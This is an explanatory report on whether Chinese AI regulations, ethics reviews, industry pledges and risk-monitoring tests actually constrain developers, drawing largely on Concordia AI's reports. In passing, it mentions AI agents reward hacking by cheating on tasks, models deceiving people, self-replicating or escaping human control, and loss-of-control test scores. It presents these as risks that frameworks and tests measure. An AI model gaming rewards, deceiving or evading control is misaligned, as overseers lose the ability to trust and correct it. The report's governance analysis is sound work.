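# Concordia AI's reports on whether Chinese AI ethics and safety norms bind developers

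## Concordia AI, its reports, and the range from binding rules to voluntary pledges

Concordia AI is a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on the safety and governance of artificial intelligence (AI). Since October 2023 it has published a series of English-language reports, *State of AI Safety in China*, and an accompanying newsletter. Policy researchers, AI companies and journalists outside China use both to follow how the Chinese state and Chinese developers handle the dangers of AI. Chinese authorities have issued a large body of regulations, ethical principles, technical standards and party resolutions on AI, and companies have also signed pledges.

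A norm constrains a developer only if the developer acts differently because of it, for example by delaying a launch or running an extra test. The number of documents is therefore a poor measure of their effect. Concordia's reports track both Chinese norms and company behaviour over several years, so they are a reasonable place to look for such effects.

### Who writes the reports, and how

Brian Tse founded and runs Concordia. His profile page at the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Brian Tse*, lists offices in Beijing and Singapore. It also lists advisory roles for Tse at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and on the safety committee of the AI Industry Alliance of China, a government-backed industry body. Concordia is therefore partly inside the Chinese system it reports on, and it has taken consulting fees from companies in the region.

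Tse wrote the 2024 edition with Jason Zhou and Kwan Yee Ng. Zhou had earlier researched Chinese data and cybersecurity policy at the US-China Business Council's Beijing office, according to his author page at DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. Ng explained the motive for the work in a Carnegie Council podcast, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). After ChatGPT launched, some influential people had described AI as a zero-sum contest and argued that China did not care about the risks. Ng thought it was still unclear how much China cared and whether it would act.

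The first edition, published in October 2023, runs to about 160 pages and covers domestic and international governance, technical research, expert opinion, company self-governance and public opinion. It came out shortly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where Tse shared it with other participants. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a deck of 107 slides published on 14 May 2024, mostly covers the half-year since the first edition. It deals with frontier AI risks, meaning severe risks from the most capable models, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks and loss of human control. It leaves out autonomous weapons and the theft of model weights.

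They worked from public documents. For the governance chapters, they maintained a database of Chinese policy texts. For the research chapter, they collected frontier safety papers with a substantial Chinese contribution and counted a research group as important if at least one member had been a senior author on three such papers. This method is better at establishing what a rule requires than what happens inside a company, as Concordia has acknowledged. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a shorter review of 2024, drops public opinion. It also covers companies' public commitments instead of their internal safety practices, because too little is known about those practices.

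Full editions came out in 2025 and July 2026. Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad announced the latter, along with an interactive companion website, in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) relays figures from the 2026 edition, including 57 frontier safety papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, and 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. That is a large increase in research, but readers abroad can easily mistake a paper from a university laboratory for evidence that a rule has constrained a developer.

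### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", which poses a translation problem in all the editions. In the 2024 edition, Concordia AI explained that AI safety concerns broadly harmful consequences, such as accidents and misuse, while AI security concerns attacks on the AI system itself. When a Chinese text does not make clear which meaning is intended, Concordia writes "safety/security".

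In official use, *anquan* also covers political security and "content security", which means keeping forbidden or harmful material out of a model's output. A Chinese standard for AI *anquan* may therefore deal with biological weapons, with what a chatbot says about Taiwan, or with both, and readers cannot tell which from the English title alone. In July 2024, the Communist Party's leadership called for oversight systems to ensure the *anquan* of AI. The official English version translated the word as "safety", though some earlier documents had translated it as "security". Concordia AI drew attention to this choice.

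### From hard to soft

Concordia sorts Chinese AI policy into five layers. In the October talk *AI Policy in China*, Ng (2024) described them as ranging from harder measures, such as binding regulations, to softer ones, such as voluntary standards.

The first layer is national guidance, which consists of statements from the top leadership that set a general direction, such as the July 2024 call for oversight systems. These statements don't bind developers directly, but ministries have to act on them. The second layer is national regulations, which have legal force. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that Article 14 of a spring 2026 regulation on AI companions bans offering minors a virtual partner or virtual family member. The third layer, science and technology ethics, contains statements of principle and a system of ethics reviews. Ten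 government departments added measures specific to AI to that system in spring 2026.

The fourth layer is voluntary standards. Most of the standards that matter for AI safety come from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, which published a technical document on security assessments for generative AI in February 2024. The fifth layer is local action. Beijing's city government issued a policy to promote artificial general intelligence in May 2023, with some safety provisions, and by October 2024 Ng counted six provincial-level governments with policies on general AI or large models. These policies are mainly meant to speed up development, but they matter here chiefly because the central government often tries a policy in the provinces before adopting it nationally.

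Concordia covers companies' self-imposed commitments separately. The main example is the AI Safety Commitments, which 17 Chinese companies made through the AI Industry Alliance in December 2024.

The order of the layers corresponds only roughly to legal force. National guidance is at the top because of who issues it, although no authority could fine a company under it. Finding out whether a norm constrains anyone means asking whether a public authority can enforce it, with a penalty or by refusing permission, whether the authority does so, and whether developers behave differently as a result.

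A law can be binding without imposing duties on developers. In October 2025, China revised its Cybersecurity Law for the first time and added an article on AI. A national statute is one of the most binding forms a rule can take, but the new article gives developers nothing to comply with. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* explains that the article belongs to a chapter on what the state will do: support research, provide data and computing power, improve ethics guidelines, and strengthen oversight.

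TC260's technical document of February 2024 has no legal force of its own, but developers follow it in the self-assessment that the law requires before a public launch. Its rules on training data are therefore binding in practice. For instance, a developer has to check at least 4,000 samples of its training data, and 96% of them must comply. The document also advises developers to watch for long-term risks, including deception, self-replication and help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Concordia AI noted that it has no concrete measures for these risks, which leaves developers to use their own judgement.

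### Generative AI registration

Generative AI registration is the clearest case of a binding Chinese AI rule. Under interim measures of July 2023, anyone who wants to offer a chatbot or an image generator to the public in China must first register it with the government. Concordia AI compares the process to a licensing regime and outlines the steps, drawing on a Chinese consulting firm and other analysts. The developer carries out a safety and security assessment, which includes testing the model against a bank of questions on the risks in TC260's document. It gives the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, access to the model before launch so that officials can verify its performance. The regulator's provincial office must then approve the model, followed by its national office.

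Baidu, Zhipu AI and ByteDance all registered their chatbots or models on 31 August 2023. Concordia AI counted at least 117 registered products by March 2024 and 302 by the end of that year. Of those 302, 238 had registered during 2024, or about twenty a month.

These counts include only approvals, not the models that the regulator turned away or that developers altered or withdrew first, where a constraint would be easiest to see. The rule still passes on all three questions. The regulator can refuse permission. The double approval and the early access show that officials apply the rule to each product. The rule also changes conduct, since few companies would volunteer to hand over an unreleased model and wait for two offices to approve it. Concordia AI judged that the rules create compliance costs that companies in most other countries do not face, even though the government had relaxed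 a restrictive first draft after hearing from industry.

The process mainly tests content. The risks in TC260's document include violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and commercial violations. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) looked at sample questions that a key body in drafting the related national standard had helped write. Some test whether a model treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, or Taiwan's democratisation as harm to national unity. It is hard to think of a commercial reason to train a model to answer this way, so such answers are probably the clearest sign of state pressure in the finished product, although China's older censorship rules would have pushed developers the same way.

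China Media Project found that 10 of the 17 companies that had signed the AI Safety Commitments contributed to the national standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Developers who help to draft a standard can steer it towards what they already do, and such a requirement would constrain them less than its wording suggests. HRIC (2026), the digital rights report of the advocacy group Human Rights in China, cites research from July 2026 which found that the political requirements have become increasingly embedded in the technical standards for generative AI.

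### The judgement of 2023, and whether it still holds

Concordia's main conclusion in the first edition was that China had built powerful tools for governing AI, namely the algorithm registry and the safety and security reviews, and that it was not then using them against frontier risks but could in future. Concordia was more tentative about the ethics reviews, which were still being developed.

Ng repeated the judgement a year later and explained how the change might come about. Developers already have to assess their own models when they register. If regulators began to worry that AI could help someone build a biological weapon, they could require developers to include that risk in the assessment. This is persuasive as a legal argument, but Ng does not address two obstacles. Registration covers services that companies offer to the public, so it would not cover a model that a laboratory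 keeps for its own use. And a question bank works for content because an official can read an answer and judge whether it is acceptable, but finding out whether a model gives real help to a weapon-maker, or evades human control, takes a different and more expensive kind of test.

Concordia AI's writing around the 2025 and 2026 editions suggests that the earlier judgement still holds for the binding rules but is now too cautious for the softer texts. In its review of 2024, Concordia AI still described registration as a check on content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. A national AI law might have changed this, but progress has been slow. The government announced the law in June 2023, yet the legislative plans for 2025 did not prioritise it, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*.

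Most of the change has been in standards and official guidance. In September 2024 TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework that discusses biological and cyber misuse and loss of control, and in January 2025 it circulated a draft list of possible standards, including some on loss of control and cyberattacks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interprets this as a deliberate choice by the internet regulator, which had not rushed to issue new binding rules after those on generative AI and kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates. The 2026 regulation on AI companions is binding, but it protects children and has little to do with frontier risks.

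Official views on the risks of advanced AI have been mixed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that late in 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that advanced AI might escape human control, but ranked the problem a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term. By the following spring, TC260 had a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to *AI Safety in China #26*, and within days TC260 had put the safety of AI agents among its priorities for the year. In September 2026, the newsletter reported in a headline that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks. If Ng was right in 2024, the authorities could turn such a warning into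 a condition of launch by revising the self-assessment, without waiting for the AI law.

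## What the ethics rules require: the 2021 norms and the reviews introduced in 2023 and 2026

China's ethics rules apply while researchers are still planning a project, earlier than generative AI registration, which comes when a company has a product to launch. In principle, the ethics rules could also cover systems that a company never offers to the public. They consist of a list of norms from 2021, a review procedure for all of science from 2023, and a version of that procedure for AI alone from 2026.

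### The 2021 Ethical Norms

On 25 September 2021, an expert committee under China's science ministry published the "Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence". They apply to anyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI. They set six basic requirements: advance human welfare, promote fairness, protect privacy, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, strengthen accountability, and improve people's understanding of ethics. They also set 18 more specific norms, including four for research and development and four for suppliers.

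*Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), translated in full in AGORA, an online archive of AI policies, contains some ambitious provisions. People have the right to halt an AI system at any time, and AI must stay "under meaningful human control". Suppliers should tell users that a product contains AI and have a plan for emergencies. Developers should make their systems auditable and predictable, though only "gradually", and should refrain from research that violates ethics. But the norms contain no tests, thresholds or deadlines, so a developer could endorse nearly all of them without changing anything.

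CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, includes a note that the norms have no method of enforcement and no punishments. After publication, the expert committee only explains the norms and guides their use. Companies may write more detailed norms of their own, but they don't have to.

Concordia gives the 2021 norms very little weight. Its November 2023 newsletter, whose account of ethics policy draws on three pages of the first edition, discusses the review system but omits the norms. The ethics slides in the 2024 edition also cover only the reviews. This seems the right emphasis for anyone interested in what developers do, although much of the 2021 wording returned in 2026 in a form that developers are held to.

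### The 2023 ethics review measures

In October 2023, the science ministry and nine other government departments issued the trial Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews, which took effect on 1 December. They cover AI, medicine, animal experiments and much else. The procedure below follows the English text in AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023).

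An organisation that works in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if its research involves "sensitive" areas of ethics, a term the measures do not define. The committee must have at least seven members, including technical experts, people with a background in fields such as ethics and law, people from outside the organisation, and both men and women. The organisation must provide staff, money and office space, and let the committee work independently.

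A review begins with the researchers' own risk assessment. If they find that the project could pose ethical risks to health, the environment, public order or sustainable development, the project leader applies to the committee. The application describes the work, its likely risks, the team's plans for controlling them and the source of funding, and includes a written promise to follow ethical requirements. At least five committee members must attend the meeting. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it, and any decision needs the support of two-thirds of those present, or four votes if five members attend. When the project involves algorithms or models, the committee should check that the design is fair, transparent, reliable and controllable.

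An applicant who disagrees with the decision can appeal to the same committee. After approving a project, the committee normally checks on it at least once a year, and it can suspend or end the work. If the risks are no greater than those of daily life, two members can do the review alone.

Some projects also need expert re-examination, a second review that the government organises. The science ministry publishes a list of the research that requires it. The original list had seven entries, three of which concern AI:

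- systems that merge humans and computers and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms, models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer "social awareness";
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

Once an organisation's own committee has approved such a project, the organisation applies to a provincial authority or a ministry, which assembles a panel of at least five outside experts. The panel has 30 days and can only approve or disapprove, with two-thirds of all its members in agreement. Anyone who carries out a listed project without passing this stage is liable to penalties, which makes expert re-examination a binding rule. The experts judge whether the committee's opinion followed the rules and was reasonable, partly in light of "the actual situation" of Chinese science and technology,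 but they don't have to test the system themselves.

Article 47 lists the violations, which include forging an approval, starting work without a review and going beyond what the committee approved. It sets no fines of its own, and the responsible agency must punish violators under other laws and regulations. Civil or criminal liability may follow in serious cases. The organisation normally investigates first, but a higher authority takes over if the organisation or its responsible staff are suspected.

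In November 2023, a few weeks before the measures took effect, Concordia AI wrote in *AI Safety in China #4* that the system "may develop into an important tool" for AI safety and governance. It noted that a party commission directly under the Central Committee had approved the plan, and it thought the level of detail would help with enforcement. It also noted that few Chinese regulations require a review during research and development, and that the entry on highly autonomous systems could cover a broad range of AI. But it found some entries unclear and said the system's significance would depend on how strictly the authorities enforced it.

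Six months later, in the 2024 edition, Concordia AI reported no policy updates on the reviews and little new information on how companies and research institutions were carrying them out. Looking back on the whole of 2024, it still counted ethics as a layer of Chinese policy but found the year's main developments in national guidance and voluntary standards. In spring 2025, legal scholars widened the scope of ethics reviews in an updated draft of a national AI law, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*, but the draft was an expert proposal with no legal force.

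Concordia is well placed to hear how the committees work in practice, but it had found little to report. This is hard to interpret, because committees may have been quietly sending projects back for changes, or they may hardly have met.

### What the 2026 measures add

On 2 April 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies issued trial measures on ethics review that apply only to AI. Most of the provisions on reviews are obligations, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026). China Daily's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, made the measures sound optional by calling them a "trial guideline".

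The government had published a draft in August 2025, and Concordia AI found the final version largely in line with it. The draft had required ethics committees only "where conditions permit", but the final text dropped this phrase. The requirement still may not apply to every organisation, although the deletion suggests it does and Geopolitechs reads it that way. Article 9 of the 2026 measures requires organisations to set up committees in accordance with Article 4 of the 2023 measures, and Article 4 makes a committee compulsory only for research in sensitive areas. The 2026 measures also explain what an organisation without a committee should do, which would be odd if every organisation had to have one.

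Such an organisation can turn to a service centre, a new type of body that provincial authorities and ministries can set up to carry out reviews, give advice and train staff. Service centres can also conduct expert re-examinations on the government's behalf, but the final text bars a centre from doing both the first review and the re-examination of the same project. Concordia noted that the draft lacked this safeguard. The centres should help small companies that can't find seven suitable people. They would also move the first review outside the developer, although the developer would still choose the centre.

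Reviewers now have six criteria: human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. Five come almost directly from the basic requirements of 2021, and transparency replaces ethical education. Applicants now have to satisfy a committee on each one. For controllability, for example, the committee asks whether the system can cope with extreme situations, whether users can intervene in its operation, and whether the team has plans for monitoring and emergencies. This is the closest the criteria come to addressing loss of control, and none of them mentions weapons or cyberattacks.

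The August 2025 draft was slightly stronger on misuse. CSET's translation of it, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), requires applicants to assess the risks from "intended use, misuse, and abuse" of their technology. In the Geopolitechs translation of the final text, applicants assess the risks of its "expected application". The two versions come from different translators, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. But if the drafters did remove misuse, the final text lacks the one phrase that would plainly have obliged a developer to consider whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

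Since 2023, organisations have had to register their committees and listed projects on a national platform run by the science ministry and report on both every year. The new measures extend this duty to service centres and require the ministries to share the information.

For violations, Article 32 refers to four existing laws: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the law on scientific and technological progress. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, confirms that the measures have no penalty structure of their own, so an official who wants to punish a company for skipping a review must find a suitable penalty in another law. As their names suggest, three of the four laws deal with networks and data, so they fit a leak of personal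 information better than a missing ethics review. The science law looks like the closest match, since both sets of measures cite it as a legal basis.

The 2026 measures give developers many new duties but rely on other laws for penalties. The Cybersecurity Law is an especially awkward one to rely on because, as Concordia AI pointed out, its 2025 article on AI gives developers no new duties.

Concordia concluded about the 2026 measures, much as it had in 2023, that their impact would depend on the details of implementation. Two government-affiliated institutes had announced plans for standards on risk assessment, committees, review procedures and the skills reviewers need. One of them, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, was also considering opening a service centre.

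### A public chatbot, from committee to waiver

Suppose a private company in Hangzhou wants to build a chatbot that will discuss news and politics with the public. Before the project goes ahead, its leader applies to the company's ethics committee. The application covers the algorithms, the sources of the training data, the testing methods, the expected users, the ethical risks and a plan for emergencies. The committee has 30 days to decide, and it might ask how the team selected its data or whether an investigator could use the logs to trace a harmful answer back to its cause.

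If the committee approves, the project needs expert re-examination, because a chatbot of this kind can influence public opinion. The company applies to the provincial authority in Zhejiang, whereas a centrally controlled state enterprise would apply to a ministry. The authority has another 30 days to reply, and it either convenes a panel or asks a service centre to do the review. The company's committee then makes the final decision based on the experts' opinion. The company registers the project within 30 days of approval, and the committee normally checks on it at least every six months. The two reviews together should take about two months, unless someone asks for more time.

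The company may not need a review by outside experts. Article 34 of the 2023 measures exempts a listed project from expert re-examination if the project already requires official approval, or something similar, and ethical compliance is a condition of that approval. Article 26 of the 2026 measures applies the same idea to AI and names generative AI services as one of the areas concerned. A public chatbot must be registered before it launches. If registration counts as covering ethics, the company can skip the re-examination, and only its own committee will have reviewed the project's ethics before development starts.

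The waiver gives up the early outside check that Concordia singled out in 2023 as unusual. SESEC says the waiver reduces the administrative burden, and it's reasonable not to make a company prove the same thing to two sets of officials, but the two checks look for different things. Registration mainly tests a finished model's answers, whereas the ethics review is supposed to consider the system's design and whether people can control it. By the time of registration, the company has already paid for training and has a strong reason to fix the answers and leave the design alone.

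Another risk is that each procedure relies on the other. According to Geopolitechs, companies have to submit proof of an ethics review when they file their algorithms. If officials accept the internal committee's approval as proof, and the filing is then used to waive expert re-examination, nobody outside the company may ever have examined the ethical questions. Neither article specifies who decides whether a registration covers ethics well enough.

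A model that a company keeps for internal use, however, doesn't need registration as a public service, so the company can't use that registration to get a waiver. If the model is on the list, the company has to go through the outside expert review. The ethics rules could add most to the existing system in these cases, but only if someone decides that the model is on the list.

### How far the reviews constrain developers

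The company decides whether its own project needs review. Its researchers carry out the risk assessment that determines whether they need to apply for a review, and its committee determines whether the project is on the government's list. If either answer is no, the company need not send the project to the provincial authority, which may never learn that the company had a decision to make. Geopolitechs compares the system to the regulation of medicines. Both involve repeated checks after approval, but the comparison doesn't fit the approval itself, because a drug company can't approve its own drug.

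Internal review has some value, and hospitals and universities in many countries use similar committees for research on human subjects. The Chinese rules require outside members but don't specify how many. At a meeting of five with one outsider, the other four have enough votes to approve a project over the outsider's objection. The company must also "ensure" the committee's independence, but the rules don't explain how to do this when the committee wants to stop a product the company is counting on.

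The vagueness of the list makes this worse. Concordia complained in November 2023 that the categories were unclear, and the three AI entries in the 2026 list are nearly the same as before. For example, an AI agent that writes and runs software for hours without supervision is highly autonomous, but a committee could argue either way about whether a software company counts as a situation involving "safety risks". The narrower reading saves the committee's employer a month. A general-purpose model that could help with a biological weapon isn't clearly on the list unless it falls under another heading, such as the power to influence opinion.

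The most useful evidence that the ethics reviews bind developers would be a penalty for an unreviewed project, a refusal by an expert panel, or a design that a company changed because its committee insisted. Concordia's accounts of the reviews from November 2023, May 2024 and spring 2026 contain no such case, but they mainly cover the rules and the plans for carrying them out. Cases could easily exist without reaching the public, because the annual reports go to the science ministry's platform and neither set of measures requires anyone to publish them or the decisions behind them. Of the tests that registration passed, the ethics reviews pass the one about legal power, at least for listed projects. It remains unproven whether officials use that power and whether developers build anything differently as a result.

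The most likely effect so far is on how companies organise themselves. Officials can easily see whether a company has registered an ethics committee, so a company has good reason to set one up and file its reports, whether or not it thinks the reviews are useful. This constrains the company only slightly until the committee changes a project.

The government could strengthen the reviews without a new law. The industry and science ministries can revise the list at any time, and adding models with dangerous biological or cyber capabilities would bring in outside experts before development. But the government may prefer to act when models are released. On 29 June 2026, a State Council meeting under Premier Li Qiang called for better rules on science ethics, testing and certification, and Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) interpreted this as preparation for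 controls on model releases. Such controls could be far stricter than the ethics reviews. They could also make expert re-examination rarer, because a release permit with ethical conditions is the kind of approval that allows a developer to skip it.

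## What companies have promised, disclosed and shown in tests

Chinese AI companies have also made safety promises that no law requires. These promises can constrain a company even if no official enforces them. For example, a company that has publicly committed to a limit may delay a launch because it would lose customers or goodwill by breaking its word. This is more likely if the promise is specific and outsiders can tell whether the company kept it.

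### Two pledges and their sequels

In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Zhipu AI, a start-up now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. By early 2025, three Chinese companies had signed, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

The Seoul commitments are mainly about red lines. According to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), each company is supposed to decide in advance which capabilities would make a model too dangerous and what it will do if a model reaches them. Signatories also promised to look for severe threats by red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and to be open about what their models can and can't do. They had until the Paris summit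 of February 2025 to act on these promises, but faced no penalty for missing the deadline.

The AIIA commitments followed on 24 December 2024. The 17 signatories include most of China's leading developers, among them Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and MiniMax. Each promised to fund a dedicated safety team, test its models rigorously, protect its data and secure its software and hardware. They also promised to be more transparent, allow outside oversight and do research on frontier safety, especially for AI agents and robots.

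Singer found that the Chinese text closely resembles the Seoul text, with some identical wording. It goes further on data and infrastructure security, and it mentions open-source models, which matter more to Chinese developers. But it puts much less weight on red lines. A company could set up a safety team, test a model thoroughly, get alarming results and launch the model anyway without clearly violating the commitments. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when the government wanted to show it was not overregulating AI.

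The AIIA commitments had no timeline at first. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry that works closely with the alliance, then asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments. It asked for details of their safety teams and evaluation datasets and encouraged them to share their risk assessment methods, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's published frameworks. Concordia AI took this request as a sign of serious intent, but noted that the commitments had no binding enforcement.

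In July 2025 CAICT and the alliance launched a website summarising 43 common practices from the answers, which Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) described as "relatively generic" and short on detail about individual companies. The same month, a network of Chinese research institutions released a revised version of the pledge at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The first five promises stayed the same. The sixth now included preventing risks in "frontier fields" and assessing misuse in high-risk settings, but it didn't define the risks and no longer mentioned agents or robots. A new seventh promise committed signatories to international dialogue.

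Concordia reported that Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin had joined the original 17 companies. These five are better known for phones, network equipment and cybersecurity than for frontier models. DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary by Elmgren, Singer and Guest. That is hard to reconcile with Concordia's account, because the original 17 included DeepSeek. DeepSeek may have stayed on the website without endorsing the new text.

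In early February 2026, the alliance returned to the subject of AI agents and again led a set of commitments, separate from the general pledge, on agent safety. Thirteen companies signed, fewer than had signed the general pledge.

These pledges may matter more as early drafts of rules than as promises. Singer points out that in 2019 and 2020 the alliance's working groups produced an industry self-discipline pledge and recommendations that became a basis for China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that expects this to happen again has some reason to prepare, even if it thinks nobody will check whether it keeps the pledge.

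### Whether signatories kept their word

By October 2025, eight months after the Paris deadline, none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, according to Elmgren, Singer and Guest. They described compliance in the rest of the world as "patchy". Their finding doesn't establish whether companies kept the AIIA commitments, which are so general that it would be hard to show a company had broken them.

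Later evidence gives little reason to revise this. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a US-based campaign group, compared developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2025). The index noted that leaders at Z.ai had begun to speak more explicitly about existential risk, but found that this had not led to quantitative safety plans or credible ways of monitoring and controlling models inside the company. It made the same criticism of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

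Western signatories have at least published more. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies worldwide with frontier safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier. These frameworks are often weak. The Future of Life Institute thought that Meta had set its threshold for taking action too high, and that xAI had not explained what would happen if a model crossed its thresholds. The *Second key update*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, points out that frameworks are also hard for outsiders to check. Still, critics can hold a company to a threshold only if the company has published one.

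Signing a pledge is a poor guide to how a company scores. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, which had signed the Seoul commitments, to DeepSeek, which had signed the Chinese ones, and to the French company Mistral. Seven outside reviewers based the grades largely on public information and a survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer the survey. A company that discloses little may therefore be safer than its grade suggests, although the AIIA signatories among these four had promised more transparency.

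In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia, which thus helped write the kind of norm it also reports on. It is the closest Chinese equivalent to a Seoul-style framework. The framework covers seven risks, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research by AI systems. For each risk it sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line as the limit. Developers should strengthen safeguards and control deployment if a model crosses a yellow line, and suspend development or deployment if it crosses a red line.

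Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 Chinese and foreign models against these lines and found that none had crossed a red line. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026) updates the tests and adds ways to reduce the risks. The framework has the red lines that the AIIA commitments largely lack, but it is only a guideline. The lab can apply it to its own models, but other developers, such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, would have to choose to adopt it.

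### What companies disclose

In May 2024 Concordia AI called companies' internal ethics and governance practices "largely a black box". It had looked at what Shanghai AI Lab, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek published with their new models. All three described efforts to make their models follow human intentions or avoid harmful content, but none reported testing for frontier risks. Shanghai AI Lab said it had reduced "reward hacking", in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted, but did not explain how it had measured this. DeepSeek's paper on its V2 model named alignment with human values as a goal but reported no results on any safety benchmark.

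Companies said more about risks in general. Alibaba and Tencent published substantial reports on frontier safety in the winter of 2023–24, and Tencent's included a chapter on aligning large models with human values. Concordia AI reported that at a Beijing conference in June 2024, the head of Baichuan compared advanced AI's potential to cause human extinction with that of nuclear bombs, and the head of Moonshot AI raised the possibility of a model "possessing its own intentions". These statements make it harder to argue that Chinese developers are unaware of the risks, but they do not show what the companies do before a launch.

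In December 2023, Ni Xingjun, senior vice president of the financial technology company Ant Group, said that nearly 20% of the technical staff on its large-model team worked on ethics. Concordia concluded that outsiders couldn't verify this, but thought it might show that Chinese companies have incentives to improve their safety practices. It also found some indirect support in the fact that Ant employees led the writing of an international standard on security testing for large language models, published in April 2024.

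The standard shows that Ant had people with relevant expertise, but not how many. To check the figure, an outsider would need to know the size of the team, how much of these employees' time went to ethics, and what Ant counted as ethics. An engineer who filters politically forbidden answers might qualify, although the registration rules would require much of that work anyway. Even an accurate figure would not show that a norm had caused the spending, because Ant handles people's money and so has strong commercial reasons to make its models reliable.

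When Ant made the claim, several prominent Chinese experts, including the investor Kai-Fu Lee, supported a minimum share of staff or funding for safety, with suggestions between 10% and 20%. Ant's figure put it at the top of that range. Ant therefore had a reason to define ethics work broadly, though this doesn't make its claim false.

In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter covered how DeepSeek limits reward hacking, in which AI agents cheat on their tasks. This is a more technical safety topic than any Concordia had found in the V2 paper. But DeepSeek would have had good reason to work on the problem without any pledge, because an agent that cheats is also a bad product.

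### What the tests show

Independent tests avoid some of these problems because a tester can examine a released model without relying on its developer's account. In late 2025 Concordia launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covers models from 15 developers in China and elsewhere. The platform gives each model a Risk Index, where a higher number means greater risk, in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

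The first results were discouraging. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that, over the previous year, the highest risk index reached by any model rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. This measure is a running record, so it can't fall, and one unusually risky model can raise it even if most others have become safer.

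OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at a low risk level throughout. Risk levels for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models spiked early and then declined, including for cyberattacks. All three Chinese developers had signed the AIIA commitments in December 2024. The timing of the declines roughly fits the idea that the pledge made them more careful, but it fits other explanations just as well, such as foreign customers asking for safer models or young companies learning from their first releases. Comparing these developers with similar Chinese developers that had not signed would help to separate the explanations.

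In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that misuse is easier to see. A customer, journalist or official can ask a chatbot for malware and publish the answer, but a tendency to escape human control may not appear in ordinary use. Chinese rules are also much less specific about loss of control than about content, though this can't be the whole explanation because Concordia's platform also covers Western companies.

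In August, Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, and if that version uses harder tests or a different scale, the increase isn't directly comparable with earlier ones. Even so, a rise this large about a year and a half after the AIIA commitments makes it hard to argue that the pledges are keeping the risk down. Models were also becoming more capable, so the pledges may still have slowed the increase.

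CAICT runs a separate set of state-backed tests. Its AI Safety Benchmark, started in 2024, initially focused on content, data security and ethics, with a few questions on whether models showed hostility to humanity. The results it published in 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models. The coding tests covered 15 open-source models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu AI and two from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT rated two of the models high-risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable".

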